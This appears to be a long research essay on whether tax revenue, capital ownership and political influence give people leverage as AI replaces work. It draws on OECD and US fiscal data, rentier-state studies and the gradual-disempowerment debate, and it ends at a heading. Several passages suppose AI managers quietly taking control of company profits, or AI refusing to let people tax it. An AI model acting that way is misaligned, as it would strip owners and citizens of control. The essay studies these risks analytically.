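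Their leverage may not last if the company achieves its aims. Franzen reports that Anthropic hopes to deploy millions of copies of Claude that can work independently for long periods. If those copies could also develop the next model, threatening to resign would give employees much less leverage, even if the company still employed all 5,300 people.

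## How far does government revenue depend on people's work?

When AI takes over a job, the government loses the taxes that came with it. If this happens to enough jobs, the state's budget depends less on its people. The share of tax revenue that comes from work tracks how far this has gone:

work's part of revenue = (social security contributions + payroll taxes + income tax on wages + consumption taxes paid out of wages) ÷ total tax revenue

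Suppose a nurse and a landlord are a country's only taxpayers. The nurse pays $8,000 in income tax and $3,000 in sales tax, and the job brings in another $9,000 in social security contributions. The landlord pays $20,000 in taxes on rent and purchases. Work then accounts for $20,000 of the $40,000 in revenue, or 50 percent.

### Building the indicator

The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) sorts each member country's taxes by what they fall on, such as income, payrolls, property or purchases. This covers most of the formula, but it doesn't separate income tax on wages from income tax on dividends, pensions or self-employment. A companion chapter (OECD, 2025) makes that split for 29 countries. On average, income tax on wages was 6.0 percent of GDP and all personal income tax was 8.6 percent, so wages supplied about 70 percent of personal income tax.

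The table applies that 70 percent to every row except Denmark, where the OECD's figures imply 68 percent. It also assumes that only 60 percent of consumption taxes come out of wages, because households also spend pensions, benefits and investment income. Payroll taxes other than social security contributions are small in most countries, and the table leaves them out. All figures are percentages of total tax revenue in 2023, at all levels of government.

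| | Social security contributions | Income tax on wages | Consumption taxes paid from wages | Work's part of revenue | Corporate income tax |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Germany | 38.4 | 18.5 | 16.0 | **72.9** | 6.0 |
| United States | 23.5 | 28.0 | 10.0 | **61.5** | 8.6 |
| OECD average | 25.5 | 16.6 | 18.8 | **60.9** | 11.9 |
| Denmark | 0.2 | 38.9 | 16.9 | **56.0** | 8.4 |
| Norway | 22.2 | 16.1 | 13.8 | **52.1** | 28.8 |
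| Chile | 5.6 | 6.5 | 32.5 | **44.6** | 25.3 |

Denmark and Germany both have large welfare states, but Denmark funds its welfare state mostly through income tax, and a quarter of that tax is paid on pensions and benefits. Chile gets more than half of its revenue from consumption taxes, so its figure depends heavily on the assumption that 60 percent of those taxes are paid out of wages. If only half were, the share of revenue that comes from work would fall by 5 percentage points in Chile and by less than 2 in the United States.

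The result also depends on whether taxes on self-employment and pensions count as revenue from work. The table doesn't count income tax on self-employment, although part of that income is pay for work. In Poland, self-employment supplies 38 percent of income tax. Pensions are partly a reward for past work, but tax on a state pension only returns some of the government's own money.

Owners who relabel their income can cause false alarms here too. In the Netherlands, the share of income tax that came from wages fell from 64.2 percent in 2022 to 56.0 percent in 2023. The OECD attributes the drop to owners of private companies, who paid themselves extra profits before a tax reform took effect in 2024.

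For countries with oil or large public investments, the indicator's denominator should be all public revenue. The OECD counts only taxes, which leaves out royalties, dividends from state companies and returns on a national fund. Including these would lower Norway's figure, and it is the only sensible method for a state such as Saudi Arabia.

### What US federal receipts show

The RAND study *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) reports that 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024 came from individual and payroll taxes, which it describes as taxes on labor income. That figure overstates labor's share because individuals also pay income tax on dividends, capital gains and the profits of pass-through businesses. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts labor's share at about three quarters.

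The U.S. Treasury (2025) reported receipts of $5,235 billion for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, including $2,656 billion of individual income tax and $1,748 billion of payroll taxes. If 70 percent of the income tax came from wages, work supplied 69 percent of federal revenue through these two taxes. That figure leaves out the small part of revenue that workers paid through tariffs and taxes on goods such as fuel.

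Taxes that employers withhold from pay are a faster measure, because the government counts them every month. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026), withheld taxes made up 67.1 percent of receipts from October 2025 to April 2026, down from 69.3 percent a year earlier. The share fell because tariff revenue more than tripled. Without tariffs, it rose slightly, from 70.6 to 71.2 percent. Much of the tariff revenue was temporary. The U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) shows that customs receipts in July were minus $9 billion, because refunds exceeded collections.

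Corporate income tax fell by 23 percent over the same seven months, even though corporate profits were high. Part of the drop is probably due to a 2025 law that lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. The labor share has reached record lows, but the federal government depends on work for revenue about as much as before, because Congress has chosen to tax profits lightly.

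Corporate tax supplied roughly 20 to 25 percent of US federal revenue in the 1950s and 1960s and now supplies about 9 percent, according to *Where Does Federal Tax Revenue Come From?* by CBPP, a US think tank. Profit shifting to low-tax countries and the rise of pass-through businesses contributed to the decline. Across 135 countries and territories, however, corporate tax rose from 12.3 percent of tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3 percent in 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026).

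Rich countries as a group have not clearly moved away from taxing work. Between 2011 and 2023, the share of income tax that came from wages fell in 19 of 29 OECD countries, but income tax on wages rose relative to GDP in 18. Average tax revenue reached a record 34.1 percent of GDP in 2024, and the OECD (2025) attributes the increase to labor taxes.

The indicator also leaves out borrowing, which paid for 29 percent of US federal spending in the first ten months of fiscal 2026. The full-year deficit was $1.99 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). A government that borrows this much also depends on its lenders, although they lend partly because they expect future workers to pay taxes.

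### When income moves from workers to owners

Suppose a government takes 28 percent of labor income and 15 percent of capital income. Its revenue, as a share of total income, is

revenue = 0.28 × labor share + 0.15 × (1 − labor share)

| Labor share | Revenue from labor | Revenue from capital | Total revenue | Labor's part of revenue |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 16.8% | 6.0% | 22.8% | 74% |
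| 50% | 14.0% | 7.5% | 21.5% | 65% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 13.5% | 16.3% | 17% |

A 10-point fall in the labor share costs the government 1.3 percent of national income. The government could recover the money by raising the tax rate on capital from 15 to 17.6 percent, but the share of revenue that comes from labor would then fall further, from 65 to 61 percent. Raising the tax rate on labor to 30.6 percent would bring in the same amount and raise labor's share of revenue to 67 percent, but it would take more from workers, whose share of income has already fallen. A policy that helps the budget or workers' incomes can therefore make the state less dependent on work.

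The loss would be larger if owners pay less than 15 percent. Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* cites an estimate by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo that the effective US tax rate is around 25 percent on labor and closer to 5 percent on equipment and software. At those rates, the same fall in the labor share would reduce revenue by 12 percent instead of 6.

The gap is hard to see in the headline rates. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) gives the top federal rates as 37 percent on wages, 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. An owner who pays the corporate tax and then the top capital gains rate on the remainder loses about 40 percent of the profit in total. But many owners hold their shares in retirement accounts or charitable endowments, which pay little or no tax.

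The US think tank ITIF (2026) argues that AI won't destroy the tax base, and calculates how far the labor share would have to fall before revenue dropped below its starting level in a growing economy. In the example above, if income grew by 4.5 percent a year for ten years, the government would collect more dollars than at the start even if the labor share fell to zero. But the cost of pensions, health care and public salaries would also grow. And a government that kept all its revenue while the part from labor fell to zero would have no financial reason to care about its citizens' work.

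Price and Suresh show that tax revenue also depends on what AI companies charge. Suppose AI replaces an accountant who earned $100,000 and paid $28,000 in tax. If a monopolist can charge nearly $100,000 for the AI, most of the salary becomes profit, and the government collects up to $15,000. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of running the system, the accountant's former clients save the money and there is almost no profit to tax. Tax revenue can therefore fall even if the economy produces as much as before.

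Price and Suresh also point out that well-paid office workers provide a disproportionate share of federal revenue. The government could therefore lose a lot of revenue before most people lost their jobs.

### Taxes for an economy with little paid work

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a government could ever collect from labor. A higher tax rate brings in more from each hour of work but also leads people to work less. If *s* is the labor share and ε measures how strongly people's hours respond to their pay after tax, then

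largest possible labor tax revenue ÷ output = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

With ε at 0.5, the revenue ceiling is 46 percent of output when the labor share is 60 percent. Once the labor share drops below about 29 percent, the ceiling falls below the 25.6 percent of output that US governments collected in 2023. At a labor share of 10 percent, the ceiling is 9.5 percent of output, and reaching it would require a tax rate of 95 percent.

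Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend a shift to consumption taxes as labor income shrinks. A constant consumption tax of 25 percent has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages and on the wealth people already own, since every $100 they spend buys $80 of goods. Owners pay the tax when they spend their money, but it doesn't discourage them from investing. Replacing all US taxes would require a rate of about 37.5 percent.

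Their second stage is more speculative. AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, might reinvest most of what the economy produces, leaving little consumption to tax. The government would then have to tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4 percent. If AI capital worth $100 grew to $120 in a year, the government would take $4.80 for people to live on and leave $115.20. Under another plausible assumption about how people value future consumption, the best rate rises to 11 percent.

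Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, considers a heavier tax on capital less radical than this because most countries already tax dividends and profits, partly to make the economic system seem legitimate. Weinzierl's more serious objection is that if people no longer control the AI, it is unclear why the AI would let them tax it.

Each option would make the state depend on different people.

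| Source of revenue | Whom or what the state would depend on |
|---|---|
| Higher taxes on wages | The people who still have well-paid work |
| Consumption taxes | Anyone with money to spend, including owners |
| Taxes on AI companies' profits or computing equipment | A small number of companies |
| A public fund that owns shares in AI companies | The companies' success, with no need to collect tax from citizens |
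| Taxes on AI shares that every citizen owns | Citizens, as owners |

Consumption taxes preserve less leverage than they seem to. Suppose the government gives a person without a job $20,000 a year and charges a 25 percent consumption tax. If the person spends it all, the government gets $4,000 back. Official figures would show a citizen paying tax, but the state would be $16,000 better off without that citizen. The indicator therefore counts only the consumption taxes that people pay out of wages.

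Broad share ownership, which Korinek and Lockwood call Universal Basic Capital, gives citizens an income that doesn't come from the state. A public fund could pay them as much, but the government would decide who receives the money. The two would therefore affect citizens' leverage quite differently, though Korinek and Lockwood treat them mainly as ways of sharing gains and insuring against uncertainty.

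### Taxing tokens

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. Tokens are the units of text, often parts of words, by which AI companies bill for the use of their models. With a 10 percent tax, an AI company would owe 10 cents on every dollar of tokens it sold. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the AI, so countries without AI companies would also benefit.

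AI companies could underreport their token counts, so Irwin, Wu and Barez want the cloud companies that run the models to check them. A cloud company would first try to verify the count from the outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system itself. The plan still lacks a good way to cover firms that run a model on their own computers. Token counts also vary between models and languages, so the same sentence can be taxed more in one language than in another.

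The proposal exempts AI that businesses use to produce something else, in line with Korinek and Lockwood's advice. A tax on business inputs would add to costs at every stage of production, an objection the Cato Institute (2026) also raises. But the exemption covers most of the AI that replaces workers. The token tax would apply to someone who used a chatbot to plan a holiday but not to a company that replaced its bookkeepers with AI agents.

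A tax on AI would also raise little money so far. A 10 percent tax on all of Anthropic's revenue, including sales to businesses, would raise about $3.3 billion a year at the pace of early 2026, less than a tenth of 1 percent of federal receipts. Michel argues that even a 100 percent tax on AI would not cover the current federal deficit. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* concludes that closing the gap between taxes on labor and capital would probably help the budget more than a narrow tax on AI.

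A token tax would therefore replace little lost revenue today. It would be useful for setting up a system to collect tax from AI companies before the government badly needs it.

### Do governments that tax less listen less?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have little incentive to give citizens representation. Irwin, Wu and Barez make the same argument and compare such states to oil producers. Neither paper tests this argument, but political scientists have studied oil states for decades.

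Hossein Mahdavy described the rentier state in a 1970 study of Iran. Such a state can provide services without taxing its people, so they have less reason to demand a say in how it spends its money.

This theory is about political voice more than poverty. Most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman do not live in abject poverty, though Irwin, Wu and Barez include both, along with Venezuela, among countries where most citizens do. The rulers of the two Gulf states have spent heavily on public jobs, health care and cheap energy for citizens while allowing them little control over the government, which resembles relative disempowerment.

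In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that exported more oil relative to their GDP had lower democracy scores five years later, even after Ross accounted for income, earlier scores and other differences. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil money can let governments keep taxes low and spend generously, it can pay for police and soldiers, and growth based on oil may not bring the education and new occupations that help people organize.

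Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil countries may have been undemocratic for other reasons. Suppose a country with oil scores 2 out of 10 for democracy and one without oil scores 8. If the first country also scored 2 before it found oil, oil may have caused none of the difference. Their paper *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to the 19th century. Countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some results suggested that they became more democratic.

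Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that this long view mixes two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned much of the world's oil and kept a large part of the profits. Governments then took over the industry as prices soared. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found no harm to democracy in the earlier period but a clear negative effect in the later one. If they are right, the effect on democracy depends on how much of the money reaches the government, and most governments currently receive very little from AI.

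*The Political Resource Curse* (2014), by David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Clark, reports that in 166 countries from 1816 to 2006, dependence on resources made dictatorships less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. This is the most encouraging result for today's democracies, but few of the democracies in the data got most of their revenue from resources, and none could run its economy without its people.

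In a 2020 paper, Jonathan Weigel studied taxation directly through an experiment in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where most residents had never paid a formal tax. The government sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighborhoods. About 12 percent of owners in those neighborhoods paid, compared with almost none elsewhere. Residents of the neighborhoods with collectors were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of roughly a third.

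Lucie Gadenne (2017) found that Brazilian towns improved their schools when they became better at collecting their own taxes, but not when they received extra grants from the central government.

These studies support the claim that people watch a government more closely when it taxes them, and that governments may spend tax revenue more carefully. They don't show that a country would lose its democracy if taxes on its people fell. Ross found in a 2004 study that the overall level of taxation didn't predict democracy. Governments became more democratic when taxes were high relative to the services people received, which suggests that citizens object more to getting too little for their taxes than to the taxes themselves.

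### Norway and Kuwait

Norway had parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for all adults from 1913, so when it found its first large oil field in 1969, voters and parliament could already decide what would happen to the money. The country saves most of its oil income in a national fund and limits how much of that money the government can spend each year.

Norway also never stopped taxing its people. Excluding corporate income tax, which comes largely from oil companies, Norwegian governments collected 29.6 percent of GDP in taxes in 2023, almost the same as the OECD average of 29.9 percent. Norway's democracy may have survived because of its older institutions or because the state kept relying on taxpayers, and we can't separate the two explanations using one country's history.

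Before oil exports began in 1946, Kuwait's ruling family depended on merchants for money. The merchants used this leverage in 1938 to win an elected council, though the ruler soon dissolved it. Jill Crystal's *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) describes how they later gave up much of their political role in return for a share of the oil wealth. Kuwait still established an elected parliament in 1963 that was unusually strong for the region. But the emir has been able to suspend it three times, most recently in May 2024 for up to four years, without risking the state's main source of income.

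The comparison suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue if they are in place before it arrives. It is less clear whether they would survive losing the old sources, since Norway kept its old sources.

### Where AI differs from oil

An oil field can't be moved, but an AI company can shift its profits to a low-tax country by transferring ownership of its models to a subsidiary there and paying that subsidiary large fees. Robert Bates and Donald Lien argued in 1985 that European rulers gave more say to people whose wealth could move, because they could escape taxes they had not agreed to. By this logic, a state that relied on AI companies would listen more to those companies as well as less to everyone else.

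Ireland may be a better guide here than Saudi Arabia. Corporate tax supplied 21.5 percent of Ireland's tax revenue in 2023, much of it from a few foreign multinationals. In 2016, the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple. Ireland remained a democracy, but its government fought the order in court until it lost in 2024.

Oil also makes governments rich in a way that AI might not, because most oil states own their oil, while private investors own most AI companies. A government has to pass and enforce taxes to get a share of those companies' profits. Many countries have no large AI company. If AI replaced their workers, these countries could lose labor taxes without gaining much other revenue, and become poor states rather than rentier states.

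AI companies also sell much of their product in their home countries, whereas oil states export most of their oil. As long as voters and the firms that serve them are important customers, AI companies could lose sales by angering the public. This protection for the public would weaken if wages fell and AI companies sold mainly to governments and each other.

The comparison with oil may be too mild in one respect, though. Oil revenue can pay soldiers, police and tax inspectors but can't do their jobs, so even the richest ruler needs people who will follow orders. AI could eventually both bring in revenue and do some of that work.

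## Does a falling labor share mean that people lose influence?

When the labor share falls, the income that workers no longer receive still goes to other people. Whether people in general lose influence therefore depends on who owns the capital and how much control ownership gives them.

### Davidson's objection

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, finds the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument unconvincing. He accepts that AI may end wages. But he argues that if AI systems earn nothing for their work, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. These owners could have AI invest their money, so they wouldn't need to understand the new economy to keep up with it.

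Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion, of which workers receive $600 billion and owners $400 billion. AI then takes over all the work and output doubles. The labor share falls from 60 percent to zero, but people still receive the whole $2,000 billion.

Paying AI systems might not do much to change this. Companies can keep making copies of an AI system as long as each copy earns more than it costs to run, so Davidson expects competition to push AI wages down toward the cost of computing power. A copy that earns $100 a day and costs $100 a day to run can't save anything. If AI wages stayed higher, governments could tax more than half of them and give the money to people.

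Davidson reasons similarly about politics. A few dozen people lead the most powerful states and AI companies, and truthful AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose control. He can imagine everyone losing power even if AI does what its developers intend, but he guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power among people, or a catastrophe caused by AI with goals its developers didn't intend.

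Despite this objection, Davidson agrees that AI could take influence from most people, and finds the argument much more convincing if a few owners and officials keep theirs. For someone whose influence comes mainly from work, a falling labor share would be bad news whether or not those few keep their influence.

### What most people own

Few people own enough to replace their wages. The table shows how US labor income, capital income and stocks are divided.

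| Group | Labor income | Capital income | Stocks and mutual funds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bottom 90 percent | About 60% | About 20% | 13% |
| Top 10 percent | About 40% | About 80% | 87% |
| Top 1 percent (part of the top 10) | About 10% | More than 50% | About 50% |

The income columns use Treasury Department estimates from Platypus Economics. The last column ranks households by wealth in the third quarter of 2025. It combines the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) with dollar amounts from its *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026) and a companion series for the next 9 percent.

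Under these proportions, the bottom 90 percent receive about 44 percent of all income when the labor share is 60 percent. If the labor share fell to 50 percent, they would receive about 40 percent. If wages disappeared and the ownership of capital stayed the same, they would receive about 20 percent, while the top 0.1 percent would receive nearly a third.

Workers could buy more stock while they still earn wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* describes this as the best case, and warns that democratic governments could become less stable if workers own little of the capital. Stocks made up a record 33 percent of US household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), but ownership has narrowed. According to the Federal Reserve, the share of stocks held by households between the middle and the top 10 percent fell from 21.2 percent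 in 2002 to 11.6 percent in early 2026. The bottom half held 1.1 percent.

The top 1 percent's stocks gained about $4.4 trillion in the year to the third quarter of 2025, roughly seven times the value of everything the bottom half held. The top 1 percent's share of all wealth reached 31.7 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026).

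Poorer households also tend to own the wrong kind of capital to gain from AI. Trammell and Patel note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. A cheap house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has also risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, and most small savers can't invest in these companies. Anthropic's planned share offering would open one of them to the public, but only after years of rapid growth.

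Workplace savings plans, such as 401(k)s, are the main exception. The Federal Reserve counts them separately from the stocks in the table. The top 1 percent hold only about 12 percent of these savings, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* (2026) and its series for the top 0.1 percent. A nurse with a large 401(k) could gain something when income moves from labor to capital, but a young person who can't get a first job has no workplace plan to contribute to.

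### Do owners control what they own?

Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that even large owners might lose control of their companies. Managers know a company from the inside and work on it full time, while an investor with small stakes in hundreds of companies has little reason to watch any of them closely. AI managers could work faster than people and in ways that investors can't follow, so human owners might lose practical control long before they lost their shares.

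Savers who invest through funds have even less control, because fund managers usually vote the shares bought with their money. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019) that three fund managers cast about a quarter of the votes at large US companies.

Millidge also expects people's share of total capital to shrink, because new companies capture much of the growth in a changing economy. If existing owners kept 99 percent of their share each time the economy renewed itself, they would still own half of all capital after 69 rounds. If they kept only half each time, they would own about 3 percent after five. But in today's economy, the newcomers are human founders and investors. Dilution would therefore concentrate or reshuffle wealth among people, as Davidson expects, unless AI systems could own property or control companies for themselves.

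Davidson sees no competitive reason to let them, since an owner can have an AI system make as much money as possible without giving it any of the profit. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses companies run by AI, also notes that a human owner would be reluctant to let the AI spend the company's assets on its own goals. It adds that people could still vote and regulate AI.

David Duvenaud, a coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out in an interview with Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* reply that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. But a rich family with little political power is still relatively disempowered, so its wealth doesn't refute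 Duvenaud's point.

Kings are a weaker example of a gradual loss of power. Jan Kulveit notes that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. But a commenter on Davidson's essay objects that kings gave up much of their power after rebellions and executions, which looks more like a takeover.

The disagreement about control depends partly on whose interests AI systems serve. If all owners had AI that faithfully served their interests, managers could no longer exploit knowing things the owners don't. Kulveit expects AI in governments and companies to serve the institution instead, leaving human leaders to approve decisions they no longer shape. Davidson asks why those leaders wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals.

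Ownership also depends on enforcement. Kulveit argues in *Post AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) that a property right is often just a row in a database, and that it matters only if a state is able and willing to enforce it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Davidson replies that people already depend completely on the state to enforce their property rights. But a worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage, while someone who lives on investments could lose their income as well.

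These replies show how owners might lose influence but don't show that they will. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep collecting a small part of AI's income forever.

### Three losses behind one number

When the labor share falls, workers may be losing influence to owners, many owners may be losing it to a few, or people may be losing it to AI systems. In every case of the invented economy below, total income is $100 billion and the labor share falls from 60 to 40 percent. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the starting distribution follows the Treasury's estimates.

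| | At the start | Workers lose to owners | Many owners also lose to a few | People also lose to AI systems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wages | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Bottom 90 percent's capital income | 8 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Top 10 percent's capital income | 32 | 48 | 56 | 48 |
| Capital income that people control | 40 | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| **Labor share** | **60%** | **40%** | **40%** | **40%** |

Data on wealth and pensions would show ownership becoming more concentrated but would miss a loss of control to AI systems, because AI managers could control how companies use $45 billion of profits that still legally belong to people. Detecting that loss would require data on control rights, such as whether shareholders can replace a company's management, whether they ever do, and who decides how to spend its profits.

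No official statistic covers this. Researchers could start with public companies by counting how often shareholder votes change a management decision. The votes would have to reflect people's own judgment, though. If fund managers let AI systems decide how to vote, high turnout would not be evidence of human control.

Broad ownership doesn't guarantee influence over governments either. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay later revised for Drago and Laine's series, warns that existing powers could become harder to challenge even if everyone had enough money. The essay is more concerned with this than with inequality.

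### When the labor share and influence part ways

Two countries could both have a labor share of 10 percent but give their citizens very different amounts of influence. In one, every adult owns an equal block of voting shares that nobody can take away, so citizens can vote out a company's directors. In the other, a ruler owns everything and sends each citizen a monthly check for the same amount, and citizens have no way to make the ruler keep paying.

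Davidson suggests reaching the first situation through a version of Universal Basic Capital, in which the state would tax AI, give everyone money to invest, and let them spend only the returns. Trammell and Patel also prefer spreading ownership of capital to sharing only its income, because wider ownership could spread power too.

Even a generous society could leave most people with little influence. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a description of the best case as "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway." In that scenario, everyone would live well, but people without much capital would have almost no chance of changing the world beyond their own social circle.

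Subsidized jobs create the opposite problem because they can raise the labor share without giving anyone leverage, like the pay for unneeded employees that Amodei imagines. Suppose employees earn $500 billion in a $1,000 billion economy, and the government spends $10 billion employing people to watch trains that run themselves. The national accounts value government work at roughly what it costs, so pay rises to $510 billion, total income to $1,010 billion and the labor share from 50 to 50.5 percent. The trains would still run if the watchers went on strike. The BLS headline series leaves out government jobs, but subsidies to private employers could raise it too.

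The labor share can also stay the same while a few specialists take most of the wages. For example, a company with value added of $100 million might employ 1,000 people at $60,000 each, then reorganize around AI and employ 50 specialists at $1 million each and 200 other people at $50,000 each. Its wage bill would still be $60 million and its labor share 60 percent, but three quarters of the jobs would be gone. Median pay, the number of employees and the top earners' share of wages would reveal the change.

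### Does workers' economic position affect politics?

Political rights can raise pay, so a falling labor share may result from lost influence as well as cause it. In *Democracies Pay Higher Wages* (1999), Dani Rodrik found that manufacturing workers earned more in more democratic countries, after accounting for productivity and national income. He estimated that wages in a country like Mexico would rise by 10 to 40 percent if it became as democratic as the United States. Higher pay at the same productivity and prices means a higher labor share. The pattern also appeared within countries over time, though other reforms that came with democracy could explain part of it.

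British labor law gives more direct evidence. Until 1875, employers could have workers prosecuted for leaving a job before their contract ended. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found in *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013) that prosecutions increased when employers needed more workers. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in counties where more workers had been prosecuted. Employers' need for labor had given them a reason to use prosecution to keep workers from leaving, and abolishing the penalties helped workers benefit from that need.

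Labor shortages have also had mixed effects on political rights. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population in the 14th century, surviving workers became more valuable. Daniel Gingerich and Jan Vogler found in *Pandemics and Political Development* (2021) that the parts of Germany with the most deaths developed more inclusive local institutions. But in much of eastern Europe, landlords later tightened serfdom to keep peasants on their land. Whether workers gained rights depended partly on whether landlords could stop them from leaving.

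Strikes have sometimes helped workers win voting rights, but not reliably. In Belgium, a general strike in 1893 pushed parliament to extend the vote to all men over 25, though richer and more educated men received extra votes. Another general strike, for equal votes, failed in 1902.

People can also win concessions without being needed at work. In 1830 and 1831, English farm workers rioted over low pay and smashed the threshing machines that were replacing them. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) that places near the riots then elected more politicians who favored reform, which helped pass the Great Reform Act of 1832. But the act mostly gave the vote to middle-class men, and the farm workers still could not vote.

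Trammell and Patel similarly argue that power can come from being necessary for production or from being able to cause destruction, so democracy might survive even if AI makes labor lose its value. Duvenaud is less hopeful. He expects people without jobs to have more time to protest, and governments to respond by restricting their freedom. Governments now have a reason to let people move around freely, because people have to get to work, but that reason would disappear if machines did the work.

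More recent research finds that automation changes how people vote. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied 13 western European countries and found that people more vulnerable to replacement by robots were more likely to support the radical right. This finding shows that workers reacted politically, not that they lost influence. It may also be a poor guide to the effects of AI. *What is Work For?* (2026) notes that AI affects both routine and non-routine office work, so measures based on routine jobs may miss many of the people it affects.

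Together, these studies give some support to the idea that workers' economic position affects their political rights. They don't show how much influence people lose for each percentage point that the labor share falls. They also all cover economies that still needed most people to work.

### Measuring influence directly

Counting strikes is not enough to measure workers' influence, because a year with few strikes could mean either that employers gave in early or that workers saw no chance of winning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' list of major work stoppages also includes only those with at least 1,000 workers, so it would leave out the strike in Three Rivers, which involved nearly 1,000.

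Outcomes are more informative. Jake Rosenfeld found in *Desperate Measures* (2006) that US strikes between the mid-1980s and 2002 were not associated with higher pay, although earlier strikes had been. The BLS labor share stayed close to 63 percent for most of that period. Even before the labor share's main decline, then, workers seem to have lost some of their ability to win higher pay by striking.

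A useful strike record would include what workers asked for, what they got and how much production continued without them. If a warehouse shipped 20 percent of its usual orders during one strike and 80 percent during another five years later, its workers would have lost leverage even if both strikes won the same raise. Such records would also provide evidence from actual strikes to compare with the earlier calculations of how much output an economy would lose if workers stopped working.

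Quitting is an individual version of a strike. The Federal Reserve's household survey found slightly fewer voluntary quits and job changes in 2025 than in 2024, and slightly more layoffs. An ordinary economic slowdown could explain these changes.

Union coverage, the share of workers whose pay and conditions a union negotiates, was about 11 percent in the United States in 2024. It is easy to measure but hard to compare between countries. In France, the law extends most agreements to whole industries, so they cover more than 90 percent of employees even though only around a tenth belong to a union. Coverage also does not measure whether a union could win a better contract.

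Researchers can measure people's influence over government by comparing the policies people want with the policies they get. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page did this for 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect on policy after controlling for the preferences of rich people and interest groups. Other researchers reply that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90 percent of these questions, and that the rich won only slightly more than half of the rest. Repeating the study regularly could still show whether policy is becoming less responsive to ordinary people as the labor share falls.

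*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed metrics don't distinguish between uses of AI that empower people and uses that disempower them. Two software teams might both have AI write all their code, but one decides what to build, understands the result and can reject it, while the other accepts whatever the AI produces. A measure of AI use would give both teams the same score. The essay suggests interviewing the people involved, asking whether they feel disempowered and testing whether they can predict what the system will do.

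It also suggests testing whether human approval makes a difference. Suppose a bank's loan officer reviews 1,000 AI recommendations and changes 20 of them. The 2 percent rate could mean that the officer approves nearly everything without looking, or that the AI was usually right. To find out, the bank could add 50 recommendations with serious errors. An officer who catches 45 of them has real control over the decisions, while one who catches 3 is probably rubber-stamping them.

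Banks could repeat this test every year, but it works best for errors that the testers already know to look for. A commenter on the essay points out that the test can also miss problems in the organization around the reviewer. An officer might notice an error but let it pass for fear of legal liability, or report it to managers who take months to respond.

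## Would these indicators give warning in time?

A warning about lost leverage is useful only if it arrives while people can still respond, and if false alarms are rare enough for people to believe it. Economists have done more work on warnings of a related event, a sudden acceleration of economic growth. The best-known attempt is by William Nordhaus, who circulated it in 2015 and published the final version in 2021.

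### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity
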